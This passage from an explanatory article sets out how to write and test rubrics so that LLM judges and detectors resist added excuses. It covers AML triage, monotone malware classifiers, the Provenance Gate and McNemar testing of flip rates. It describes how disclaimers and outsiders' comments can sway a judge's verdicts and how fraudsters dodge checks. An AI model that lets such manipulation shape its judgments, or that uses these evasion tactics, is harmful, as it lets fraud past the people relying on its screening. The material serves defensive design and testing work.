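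This check works because an owner who invents a story in June can't change what the café bought in May. A launderer who expected the question could buy food for a stall that never opened, but that costs money and takes planning. Each additional fact that should be true if the excuse is honest makes a false excuse harder to support.

### A language model that has to cite its evidence

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a similar process for anti-money laundering (AML) alerts, built around a language model. For each alert, the system retrieves a small set of evidence, which can include the customer's profile, relevant transactions, the reason for the alert, the bank's guidance and similar past cases. Every item has an identifier. The model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and lists supporting evidence separately from contradictory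 or missing evidence.

The model has to cite an item in each paragraph of its explanation. A separate program checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match the records. If a check fails, the program returns the error to the model for correction. This makes it harder for the model to treat a claim as evidence when the records don't support it.

A model can still cite evidence that didn't affect its verdict. To test for this, the researchers use counterfactual checks, in which they change one fact and run the model again. In one, they remove an important piece of evidence and see whether the model stops citing it and adjusts its reasoning or recommendation. In another, they look for the smallest plausible change that would reverse the recommendation, such as removing a payment to a high-risk account.

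An analyst could test an excuse the same way. If adding only the owner's statement to the file changes the café's alert from "escalate" to "dismiss", the model is relying on an unsupported claim.

The table compares five systems. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that were suspicious, and recall is the share of suspicious alerts that the system escalated. The last column measures how well the model responded when the researchers removed an important item.

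| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Citations that exist | Response to removed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Model trained on payment networks | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| The same with counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

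Most of the improvement came from giving the language model evidence to cite. Without that evidence, it did worse than the network model, and 38% of its citations referred to evidence that didn't exist. The counterfactual checks added only 0.03 to the F1 score, but they made the explanations much more responsive to the evidence. The full system still missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts, and nearly half of its escalations were false alarms, so a bank would need analysts to review its recommendations.

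Torres and colleagues also report that the cited evidence supported 88% of the sentences in the full system's explanations. They measured support by checking whether the evidence contained the names, amounts and dates in each sentence, so a sentence could pass even if it drew the wrong conclusion from those details.

The data were synthetic, because banks rarely release real transactions. The main set has more than 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, modelled on confidential records from the Danish bank Spar Nord. A simulator supplied further examples with known laundering patterns. These data are suitable for comparing the five systems, but they don't measure how well the systems would handle a customer who had prepared a false explanation and supporting paperwork.

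### Payments split to stay under a threshold

Launderers were adapting to known rules long before banks used language models. Since the early 1970s, US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A customer with $27,000 who wants to avoid a report can make three deposits of $9,000, which lawyers call structuring. Structuring removes a warning sign, while additive evasion adds a sign of innocence, but in both cases someone who knows the rule changes what the reviewer sees without changing the underlying conduct.

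The authorities told banks to look at more than one transaction at a time rather than lowering the threshold, which customers could still have avoided by making smaller deposits. If a bank knows that several cash deposits in one business day are for the same person, it has to add them together. Banks also have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, including those that seem designed to avoid the $10,000 report. As a result, a pattern of deposits just under the limit became a warning sign.

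In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. Waldemar Ratzlaf tried to pay a large casino debt in cash, but the casino told him it would have to report the payment. He then went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court weakened the law by requiring prosecutors to prove he knew that splitting the money was illegal, not just that he was avoiding the report. Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

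The new rules also caught honest people. A shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 of cash in the store has a good reason to make frequent deposits below that amount. The US tax authority seized money from some small businesses because of such patterns, without evidence that they had earned it illegally. In 2019 Congress restricted these seizures to money from an illegal source and cases where people had split deposits to hide another crime. A pattern that looks like evasion may justify a closer look, but reviewers still need to check it against the customer's explanation.

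### What a bank can check and a moderator can't

A bank can compare the café owner's story with records that the owner didn't write. This doesn't help if a fraudster controls the channel used to check it. The head of Peregrine Financial Group, a US futures broker, forged bank statements for years to hide that he had stolen more than $200 million from customers. When the industry's regulator wrote to the bank to confirm the balances, its letters went to a post office box that he controlled, and he sent back forged replies. The fraud collapsed in 2012, when the regulator began confirming balances with banks electronically.

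Fraudsters can also copy a real sign of legitimacy. The UK's financial regulator regularly warns about "clone firms", which use the name and registration number of an authorised company. The number passes a simple search of the public register because it is genuine. A reviewer has to check that the phone number, website and payment account in the advert also belong to that company.

Platforms can check some claims in much the same way. The guidelines in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) allow registered businesses and verified sellers to market some regulated goods if they meet strict requirements. TikTok can check its own records to see whether a seller is verified, so writing "verified" in a caption should make no difference. Before acting on a post, X sometimes asks to hear from the person it targets. This helps distinguish friends trading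 insults from a harasser who claims to be joking, since the harasser doesn't control what the target tells X.

There is usually no way to check whether someone using a reclaimed slur belongs to the group it targets. A platform could demand proof of a user's ethnicity or sexuality, but that would put the people the exception protects at greater risk. Earlier posts and replies help, though a determined user can stage those too. A judge that sees only the post will therefore make some mistakes however well the exception is worded, which strengthens the case for human review and an easy appeal.

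Screening investment adverts on social media is more like a bank's fraud screening than like moderating other posts, because an advertiser's registration, company name and payment details leave records outside the advert. A platform that lets a judge decide from the advert's text alone ignores those records and leaves the judge with as little evidence as a moderator has when deciding whether a stranger's post is a joke.

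## Writing clauses that added text cannot exploit

The audit identifies which excuses deserve credit. The wording of the rubric then determines whether someone can get that credit without earning it. Five drafting rules help, in this order:

1. Judge the harmful content first, and record the finding before considering any excuse.
2. Don't let text that the submitter controls lower the score.
3. Let an excuse matter only near the threshold, and never against a high-confidence finding.
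4. Count an excuse only after checking it, and check that it belongs to this submitter.
5. Let an unverified excuse send the item to a person, but not clear it.

The first two rules do the most to stop additive evasion. The other three give honest senders back some of the benefit that the first two take away.

### Judging the harm first

Forensic laboratories use a version of the first rule because background information can change what an expert sees in the evidence. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on working in a fixed order, partly because an official review had found circular reasoning in the case.

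In linear sequential unmasking, examiners study the evidence itself before they see anything about the suspect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for other kinds of expert, who start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. A handwriting expert, for example, would study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

A judge can follow the same order in two calls. The first reports only whether the item contains each kind of harm in the rubric. The second evaluates excuses, and runs only on items whose harm score reaches the threshold. If 50 of 1,000 items reach it, the second step adds 50 calls.

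Even with the right order, a judge could revise its first finding to fit what it sees later, so software should store that finding where the second call can't change it. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* tested how people classify deaths from a single gunshot wound, for example as homicide or suicide. Participants who saw the autopsy findings first still changed their conclusions to fit the background information they saw later. The paper suggests that the autopsy findings gave little indication of the manner of death in these cases, so participants relied more on the background information.

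Putting both questions in one prompt could let the excuse affect the finding of harm, although it would be cheaper. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's answer on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the same call, even when the text under review stays the same. For a similar reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main tests. People who rate several qualities together tend to let a good impression of one raise their ratings of the others, and language models show related effects.

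How a rubric combines the answers also matters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, warns that a plain weighted sum treats every criterion as independent. Some criteria should count only if the item first meets another. For instance, a clear explanation of fees should earn no points if the investment doesn't exist.

*CXBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle regulated customer service, shows what a recorded finding can look like. Its judge checks each requirement separately, such as whether the agent made a required disclosure or promised an outcome it couldn't support. For each one, the judge records a pass or fail, the severity, the evidence and its location in the log. One failed requirement fails the judge's whole assessment, so an agent can't make up for an unsupported promise by being especially clear about something else.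 But a minor failure has the same effect as a critical one, so a rubric author may want only serious findings to be decisive.

The sender wrote the item, so the first call still includes whatever the sender added. The question in that call therefore has to be narrow, like the content-only prompt in *Style Over Substance* that made GPT-4o-mini much harder to mislead.

Judging content alone will also cause false alarms when context changes what the content is, as with the court report that quotes a threat. The rubric's writer can reduce these by including the context in the definition of the harm. For example, "the text contains a threat" covers the court report, but "the sender threatens someone" doesn't. Someone could still disguise their own threat as a quotation, but they would have to make the whole item read like a report, not just label it "news".

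### Scores that additions can't lower

The second rule makes the rubric monotone, like the malware detector whose score no addition could lower. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, define this for a detector that turns each item into a list of features, x, and gives it a score, f(x). The detector is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

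Here x ≤ x′ means that every feature in x′ is at least as large as the same feature in x.

Suppose a judge records four features of an advert as 1 for present and 0 for absent: guaranteed returns, payment in cryptocurrency, urgency and a disclaimer. The fraudulent advert in the invented rubric is (1, 1, 0, 0) and scores 7. Adding a disclaimer changes it to (1, 1, 0, 1) and lowers its score under the original rubric to 5. That rubric isn't monotone, because adding a feature lowered the score. Giving the disclaimer 0 points fixes this.

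Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that a detector resists additions if it meets two conditions. An addition must never lower any feature, and the score must never fall when a feature rises. If someone adds to an item that already scores above the threshold, its features stay the same or rise, so its score cannot fall and the detector still flags it.

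The first condition is easy to overlook. Proportions fail it, because anyone can shrink a proportion by adding something else. If 60 of an advert's 100 words promote an investment, adding 100 words about something else cuts the share from 60% to 30%, although the sales pitch hasn't changed. A rule that applies to adverts that are "mostly" about investment has this weakness even if it never mentions an excuse.

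Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector that resists these changes is equivalent to a monotone one with its features described differently. The simplest example is a detector whose verdict is either 1 for "flag" or 0 for "clear". If no addition can turn a 1 into a 0, the verdict never falls as the item grows, which is what monotone means. A rubric author therefore can't write a rule that resists every addition without being monotone.

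But only the verdict has to be monotone. If the threshold is 5, the judge will still flag an item whose score falls from 9 to 6. The third rule uses this.

The table applies the rule to some common kinds of clause.

| Clause that additions can exploit | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|
| "Flag the advert if most of it promotes an investment." | "Flag the advert if any part of it promotes an investment with guaranteed returns." |
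| "If the advert is for a free course, return *safe* and stop." | "Apply every rule, including to adverts for free courses." |
| "Educational material is safe." | "Record whether the item gives usable instructions for fraud. An educational purpose doesn't change this finding." |
| "Decide whether the advert as a whole seems honest." | "List each sign of fraud, with the words that show it." |

Adding up the points in ordinary software is safer than asking the judge for a total. The judge reports which signs of harm it found, and a short program applies the points, so a polite tone can't affect the arithmetic. But added text could still make the judge miss a sign of harm, such as a promise of guaranteed returns, which would make the total wrong. The proof by Gimenez and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that additions never lower a feature's value.

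### What monotonicity costs

A monotone detector can't use most evidence of innocence, so it usually catches less when nobody is trying to get past it. Incer and colleagues measured this loss on 1.1 million programs scanned by the malware-checking service VirusTotal between 2011 and 2014. They dropped features that attackers could easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept those that were hard to change or easy to change in only one direction.

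An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of malware, with false alarms on 0.9% of harmless programs. The monotone one caught 61.9%, with false alarms on 1.0%. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. But the monotone detector also used only about half of the 200,000 features, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of dropping features from the effect of the monotone rule.

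They recovered most of the loss by running both detectors and flagging a program if either one did. Together, the two caught 73% of malware at a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone detector caught 56%, which no additions could hide, but an attacker might still disguise the 17% that only the other detector caught. To keep false alarms at 1% overall, each detector needed a stricter threshold than it would have had alone.

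An organisation could do the same by keeping its existing rubric and running a monotone one beside it. The monotone rubric would protect against added excuses, while the old one could still use them on ordinary items. This requires a second call per item, and the organisation would have to adjust both thresholds to avoid extra false alarms.

Microsoft has used this arrangement in its Defender antivirus service since late 2018. Its monotone models catch less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so Microsoft runs both. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotone model blocked malware that no other model blocked.

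The 2026 design by Herzog and colleagues avoids much of the performance loss from the monotone restriction. On their Android data, a monotone detector built with Incer's method had an F1 score of 23.9 out of 100, compared with 38.1 for a similar detector without the restriction. Even after the drop mentioned earlier, the new monotone design scored 38.4, higher than ten of the twelve earlier detectors tested. In another test, an attacker altered every malicious app and the detectors retrained on some of the altered apps. The best earlier detector fell from 43.6 to 32.3, while the monotone design stayed at 38.4.

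Part of the improvement came from describing the apps in more detail. Earlier detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but 85% of the distinct features in the test period did not appear in the training year. The new design uses a language model to interpret each feature's name, so it can use features it hasn't seen before.

The extra detail matters because a monotone detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging every harmless app that has all of its features. The researchers found this problem in 32% of malware with the fixed list and 3% with the full descriptions.

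A rubric author who removes credits for innocence can also make the signs of harm more specific. For example, the rubric can replace "urgency", which applies to any honest firm with a closing date, with "a countdown that restarts when the page reloads", which applies to far fewer honest firms.

Making a detector resist added content can also increase false alarms. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a detector to meet requirements such as still flagging a malicious PDF after someone inserts pages from harmless documents. They verified mathematically that it did so for most of the malicious files they tested. Its false alarm rate was 0.56%, while ordinary PDF detectors could stay below 0.1%. An earlier attempt to retrain a detector on altered files raised false alarms much more, to as high as 85%.

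### Keeping excuses near the threshold

Some cues are easy to fake but still help with doubtful cases. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, propose a compromise that they call the high-confidence property. It lets easily changed features influence the verdict only when the other evidence leaves room for doubt:

if P(malicious | x) ≥ 0.98, then the verdict on x′ is still "malicious"

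This has to hold for every x′ that differs from x only in "low-cost" features, which someone can change with little time, effort or money. To decide which features were low-cost on Twitter, the researchers looked at 6,125 posts offering accounts for sale on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost an average of $1,598, and those with longer names $298. The researchers therefore treated a very short name as expensive to obtain, but the length of an ordinary name as low-cost.

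The high-confidence property only slightly reduced performance in their test on spam accounts. An ordinary detector caught 87.0% of them, with a false alarm rate of 2.3%, while a detector with the property caught 86.1%, with a false alarm rate of 2.6%. Making the ordinary detector monotone in six chosen features also had little effect, since it still caught 86.7%. The loss, which was 13 points in the malware study, therefore varies with which features the author restricts and how much the detector relied on them.

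The test allowed an attacker to change any one of eight low-cost features, but not several at once. That is too narrow for a rubric, because a sender can add a disclaimer, a professional tone and an educational purpose to the same advert. Chen and colleagues also describe a stronger condition that limits how far the low-cost features can lower the score. In a rubric, this becomes a cap on the total of all such deductions:

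largest total deduction ≤ high-confidence line − threshold

If the threshold is 5 and the author treats any score of 8 or more as high confidence, the deductions can total at most 3 points. An item that starts at 8 then can't fall below 5, however many excuses the sender adds. A simpler version allows no deductions for high-confidence items.

In either version, the score has to come from the first call. If the judge estimates its confidence after reading the excuse, the excuse may lower the confidence and so qualify for the deduction.

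This rule doesn't protect items near the threshold, where a sender needs only a small deduction to get below it. A rubric author who allows unverified deductions there accepts some evasion in exchange for fewer false alarms. The last two rules avoid most of that trade-off by requiring that the excuse be checked or passed to a person.

### Checking that a cue belongs to the submitter

A verified cue counts only after it has been checked against a source the submitter doesn't control. It can therefore lower the score without letting submitters lower it just by adding text.

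Incer and colleagues show how this fits into a monotone detector. A trusted company's digital signature is good evidence that a program is safe, so they recorded the feature as 0 if a trusted company had signed the program and 1 if none had. An attacker can easily raise this value by removing a signature, but can't easily lower it by obtaining one. Because anyone can create a signature, the researchers trusted only well-known companies that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the dataset.

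The same change works for the advert rubric. Let H be the points for signs of fraud, and let V be 1 if the registration passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. The judge flags the advert if

H − 3V ≥ 5, which is the same as H + 3(1 − V) ≥ 8

In the second version, the rubric adds 3 points for the *lack* of a verified registration and raises the threshold by 3. This gives the same verdicts without a deduction. Writing a number in the advert doesn't change V, so it can't lower the score.

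This protection depends on how reliable the check is. Microsoft describes criminals who impersonated real registered businesses and persuaded certificate authorities to issue them genuine signing certificates, so its monotone models ignore certificates altogether. A rubric author can be less strict if the check also establishes who is using the credential.

Suppose a fraudster copies a real investment firm's registration number, as clone firms do. The software should take the firm's details from the register and compare them with the advert. The advert links to a different website from the one on the register, and the payment would go to an account with no connection to the firm, so the match fails and the deduction is 0.

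The fraudster could also copy the firm's name, address and logo, so the comparison has to include something the fraud depends on, such as the link or the payment account. A fraudster who gave the real firm's website and account would be sending customers and their money to that firm.

Some honest adverts will fail the match too. A firm may have changed its website recently, or an agency may have placed the advert on its behalf. The platform can confirm such cases with the firm, using the contact details in the register, not those in the advert. This takes time, and small firms may find it harder to keep their records up to date. If failed matches prove much more common among fraudulent adverts, the author could also add points for a failed match, which would keep the rubric monotone.

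### Deciding again without outside text

Another way to apply the fourth rule is to label each piece of text with its provenance, meaning who supplied it, then check whether the decision depends on text from someone without authority to establish the facts. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) describes a version called the Provenance Gate and tests it with models that return only a probability, an option or a score, mainly one called Jev. The paper also shows that comments from outsiders can change about a third of Jev's correct decisions without adding any facts.

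The gate divides the input into three parts: the original record, additions from authorised sources, and additions from everyone else. In the earlier example of the café with unusual cash deposits, the bank's transaction data is the original record. A confirmation that the bank obtained from the festival's organisers is an authorised addition. The owner's explanation is an unauthorised one.

The gate then works as follows:

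1. The model decides with everything included, as it normally would.
2. The model decides again without the unauthorised text.
3. The system uses the second decision. If the two differ, it holds back the change and reports it.

The bank uses the second decision, which is made without the owner's explanation, so that explanation cannot change "escalate" to "dismiss". The organisers' confirmation stays in the text, so it can still justify dismissing the alert.

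The gate always checks what the model would decide without the outside text, even when the first decision has not changed. Outside text might cancel out a genuine new fact that arrived at the same time, leaving the decision the same when it should have changed. The check takes at most one extra call, and none if there are no authorised additions, because the system already has the model's decision on the record alone.

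Wang and colleagues prove that the result depends on the record, the authorised additions and the question, but not on the unauthorised text, because the model never sees that text when it makes the decision that counts. The proof doesn't establish that the decision is right, and if the model misreads the record, the gate returns the mistake.

In the tests, the gate blocked all 75 altered decisions replayed against Jev. Prompt-based defences, such as telling the judge to ignore the comments or putting markers around them, blocked between 41% and 57%, and did worse when the attacker could adapt to them. An author can therefore expect leaving text out to work better than telling the judge to ignore it.

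The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, but many judges don't. Random variation could make the gate report a change that the outside text didn't cause. This variation wouldn't give that text any influence over a single decision, but someone who could trigger the decision repeatedly might eventually get the answer they wanted.

The gate also rejects outside comments that point out a real error, unless an authorised person confirms them. An extra check for authorised additions meant to change the rule, not just the facts, caused no problems with Jev. With the smallest model in the study, the gate wrongly held or escalated 45.5% of legitimate changes.

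A more serious limit for advert screening is that the gate needs something left to judge after it removes the untrusted text. The gate works well for a bank's records, or for a post with comments and an appeal attached. But the advertiser writes the whole advert, including the promise of guaranteed returns, the disclaimer and the registration number. Removing everything the advertiser wrote would leave nothing to judge, while treating the advert as the record would keep the disclaimer in. Wang and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee because the gate can't separate unlabelled text inside the record from the rest.

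A platform can narrow the gap by collecting claims about the company in separate fields of the submission form, leaving those fields out of the first call, and sending the registration number straight to the register check. It could also keep the advertiser's bio, cover note and appeal out of the gate. Excuses inside the advert would remain, and for those the rubric's author would have to rely on asking a narrow question about harm and giving disclaimers 0 points.

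### Sending unverified excuses to a person

Some excuses may be true even though no register can confirm them. An honest firm may be exempt from registration, or a teacher may not want to prove where they work. Under the fifth rule, such an excuse can send the case to a human reviewer but can't clear it automatically, so a fraudster who adds one still faces a review.

If too many items qualify for human review, the reviewers won't be able to keep up. Wang and colleagues tested an existing defence that sends a model's less confident answers to people. It stopped 64% of the altered decisions, but it also sent 26% of the model's correct decisions on unaltered cases for review. A platform that screens millions of adverts couldn't have people check that large a share.

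A rubric can use a much narrower trigger and require review only if an item's harm score reaches the threshold, stays below the high-confidence line, and would fall below the threshold if the excuse were true. This rule excludes adverts with no signs of fraud, which don't need an excuse, and adverts that guarantee returns, which shouldn't benefit from one.

The platform should hold the item until someone has reviewed it. Otherwise, a fraudster with an unverified excuse would still get several hours of publicity, which may be all a short campaign needs. The delay hurts honest advertisers, especially if their offer really does end on Friday. The platform also has to limit repeated submissions, or fraudsters could fill the queue and pressure reviewers to approve items quickly.

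The gunshot study suggests that reviewers can be misled too. They should see the recorded signs of harm before the excuse, and they need some way to investigate the excuse, such as contacting the firm, because a reviewer who has only the advert's text is in much the same position as the judge.

### The rewritten advert rubric

The invented rubric can now apply all five rules:

1. The judge reads the advert and records each sign of fraud, with the words that show it: guaranteed returns (+4), payment in cryptocurrency (+3) and urgency (+2). A disclaimer counts 0.
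2. Software adds the points and stores the total. It clears an advert below 5 and flags one at 6 or more.
3. If the total is exactly 5, software looks up the registration number. It subtracts 3 only if the register's details match the advertiser, including the website or payment account.
4. If the advertiser gives an excuse that the register can't settle, such as an exemption, the platform holds the advert for a person to review.

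The high-confidence line is at 6 because an advert can score exactly 5 only by combining payment in cryptocurrency with urgency, and an honest firm's advert may have both. Every flagged advert that guarantees returns scores at least 6, so registration can't excuse that promise. A rubric with more signs of fraud would probably need a wider range of scores in which excuses count.

| Advert | Signs of fraud | Registration | Final score | Result |
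|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent: guaranteed returns, cryptocurrency, a disclaimer and an invented number | 4 + 3 = 7 | No check needed | 7 | Flag |
| Honest: cryptocurrency, a real deadline and its own number | 3 + 2 = 5 | Matches | 2 | Clear |
| Fraudulent: cryptocurrency, a false deadline and a real firm's number | 3 + 2 = 5 | Belongs to another firm | 5 | Flag |
| Honest: cryptocurrency, a real deadline and a claimed exemption | 3 + 2 = 5 | The register can't settle it | 5 | Human review |

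The third advert shows why the match matters. The original rubric would have subtracted 3 points for the copied number and cleared the advert with a score of 2, the same score as the honest firm's advert. The audited rubric in the earlier section would have raised a false alarm on the fourth advert, which now gets a review instead.

These rules stop a fraudster from gaining anything by adding a disclaimer or a number, but the fraudster can still gain by removing a sign of fraud. If the third advertiser drops the false deadline, the advert scores 3 and the software clears it. The fraudster can no longer use the deadline to hurry customers, but can still take their money. Giving cryptocurrency 5 points would catch this advert, but it would also catch every honest firm that accepts cryptocurrency and can't show a registration. A better solution is to look for other signs of fraud in things the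 fraudster needs, such as past complaints about the payment account.

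## Testing a rubric before it is used

A rubric author can follow all five drafting rules and still not know how a particular judge will apply the rubric. The judge may overlook a promise of guaranteed returns because a disclaimer appears next to it, even if the rubric gives the disclaimer 0 points. To find out, the author has to add the disclaimer to harmful items and count how many verdicts change.

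An ordinary accuracy test can't show whether a rubric will resist added signs of innocence. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) explain that such a test assumes future items will resemble the sample, which stops being true once senders respond to the filter. They compared eight versions of a spam filter that performed very similarly on ordinary mail, then simulated a spammer who knew the filter's weights. Once the spammer had added or disguised between 30 and 50 words per message, depending on the version, every spam message got through.

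### The procedure

1. Collect about 300 harmful and 300 harmless items, and have people label them. Include clear cases and borderline ones.
2. For each mitigating clause, write a neutral cue of the kind that honest senders use, such as a one-sentence risk disclaimer.
3. Add each cue to every harmful item, one cue at a time. Use software to check that the original text is still there, unaltered.
4. Have the judge assess the original and the version with the cue, using the same settings.
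5. Have the judge assess the originals several more times to measure the noise floor.
6. Count the verdicts that change from "unsafe" to "safe", and separately those that change from "safe" to "unsafe".
7. Run the rubric on the harmless items, including many with genuine excuses, and count the false alarms.

Model calls are cheap. *Style Over Substance* tested nine additions on 600 replies with eight judges for less than $10. Human labels cost more, so the number of items matters. Weng and colleagues calculated that 300 items gave them a better than 85% chance of detecting a 5-point rise in changed verdicts, while 200 items gave an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point rise. They chose ambiguous cases for half of their 300 items, although such cases made up only about 10% of the source, because a random sample would have contained too few to analyse.

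It also helps to test a control sentence that has the same length and position as the disclaimer but no bearing on harm or honesty, such as a sentence about delivery times in an advert. If the control changes as many verdicts as the disclaimer does, the judge is reacting to extra text in general. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a study of whether details such as names sway a model's decisions, uses 20 random word substitutions per case as a control.

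### Measuring the noise floor

Noise varies so much between judges that a rubric's author has to measure it for the judge in use. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on the same comparisons of AI answers. Between any two runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%, depending on the benchmark. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Three may be enough for an average, since Weng and colleagues found that going from three to six runs changed their noise floors by at most 0.4 percentage points.

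Two technical problems can distort the measurement. If the provider stores answers and returns them for repeated requests, the judge will look more consistent than it is. The judge may also give answers with no verdict that the software can read. This happened with about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, mostly because the model ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Making the model fill in a fixed form nearly eliminated these failures.

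A tester who drops unreadable answers may hide a weakness. In the study by Weng and colleagues, rewording the rubric changed 7.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's readable verdicts beyond the noise floor. The figure rises to 26.6% if every unreadable answer counts as a change. The test should treat unreadable answers the way the live system does. If the live system clears an item when it can't read the verdict, an unreadable answer on a harmful item is a missed case.

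Noise is also a weakness. If a judge clears a harmful advert once in every 20 attempts, an advertiser who submits it 14 times has a better than even chance of getting it through without adding any signs of innocence.

### Counting changes in both directions

Suppose the test set has 300 harmful items. The judge flags 280 of the originals and misses 20. With a disclaimer added to each item, the judge changes its label to "safe" for 14 of the 280 and to "unsafe" for 2 of the 20.

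| | "Unsafe" with the cue | "Safe" with the cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original "unsafe" | 266 | 14 | 280 |
| Original "safe" | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 268 | 32 | 300 |

The flip rate is 14/280, or 5%. The number of missed cases rises from 20 to 32.

Some of the 14 changes may be noise, and the 2 in the other direction help to estimate how many. If the judge flags an item 90% of the time, the chance that it flags the item first and clears it second is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The chance of the reverse is also 9%. So noise alone produces about as many changes one way as the other, even though far more items start out flagged.

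The McNemar test uses this fact. It ignores the 284 items whose verdict stayed the same and asks how often 16 changes would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 2 if each direction were equally likely, like 16 tosses of a fair coin. If b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction and n = b + c, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, for k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 14 and 2, this gives

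p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 65,536 ≈ 0.004

A split this uneven would occur by chance about four times in a thousand, so the disclaimer almost certainly made the judge more lenient.

The flip rate alone can't establish this. In *Style Over Substance*, adding a reflection on ethics gave GPT-4o-mini a flip rate of 4.8%. Again, 14 verdicts became more lenient, but 5 moved the other way, which is weak evidence of leniency (p = 0.064). The reflection also made the judge less consistent. When it judged the same reply several times, it disagreed with itself on 3.3% of the altered replies, against 0.5% of the originals. A tester who repeats only the originals would miss this inconsistency.

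The original and the version with the cue have to be judged the same way, either by one verdict each or by a majority of three each. A tester might take the majority of three verdicts on each original, to get a steadier baseline, but only one on the version with the cue. For the item that the judge flags 90% of the time, a change from "unsafe" to "safe" would then be almost four times as likely as the reverse (9.7% against 2.5%), even if the cue did nothing.

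Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact version of the test because it is too cautious. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For 14 and 2, that lowers the p-value from 0.004 to 0.002, which makes no practical difference, but it can matter in closer cases. In one medical study they cite, with changes of 16 and 6, the exact test gives 0.053 and the mid-p test 0.035, on either side of the usual limit of 0.05. The mid-p version is not guaranteed to stay within its stated error rate, but it did in all 9,595 scenarios they checked.

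### Many cues, and cues with no flips

A rubric with nine mitigating clauses needs at least nine tests. If none of the cues had an effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false result, the chance of at least one false result could be as high as 37%. The Holm correction keeps this chance to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/9, the second with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its limit. The disclaimer's p-value of 0.004 is below 0.05/9 = 0.0056, so the result stands if it is the smallest of the nine.

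The correction can remove many apparent findings. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways of reducing bias in judges, reports one set of seven McNemar tests in which only two results remain significant after it. *When Names Change Verdicts* has 330 tests and uses the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false results among the positive ones. That is reasonable for a first search through a long list of cues, because the tester can recheck the suspicious ones on new items.

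Both corrections reduce the risk of blaming a harmless cue but make it easier to overlook a harmful one. With nine cues, even eight changes, all from "unsafe" to "safe", would give a p-value of 0.008 and could fail the Holm limit. A rubric therefore shouldn't pass just because no result was statistically significant, since almost any rubric would pass a small test that way.

The test results put a rough upper limit on the true flip rate. Suppose the judge correctly flags 300 harmful items and still flags all of them when a cue is added. If the true flip rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no flips would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate could still be about 1%. On a platform that receives a million harmful adverts, that could mean 10,000 more missed cases.

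For other sample sizes, the upper limit on the flip rate after zero flips is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 items. The limit also applies to each subject separately. If only 30 of the 300 items concern impersonation and none of them flip, the rate for that kind of fraud could still be as high as about 10%. This matters because judges' errors tend to cluster by subject.

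### Why asking again doesn't help

Taking a majority vote over many runs reduces random errors. Yagubyan estimates that a single run of 100 comparisons contains about 14 wrong results, and that voting over 11 runs cuts this to about 5. This estimate does not show that voting also protects a judge from added cues.

Voting helps only if the judge still gets the item right more than half the time. Suppose the judge clears a harmful advert 10% of the time, and a disclaimer raises that to 70%. A majority of 11 verdicts would almost never clear the original advert, but it would clear the version with the disclaimer 92% of the time. Voting makes the judge's more common answer more likely to be the final verdict, and the disclaimer has changed which answer is more common. This is why taking the majority of three verdicts hardly lowered GPT-4o-mini's flip rate for the token refusal.

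### When the cue adds a claim

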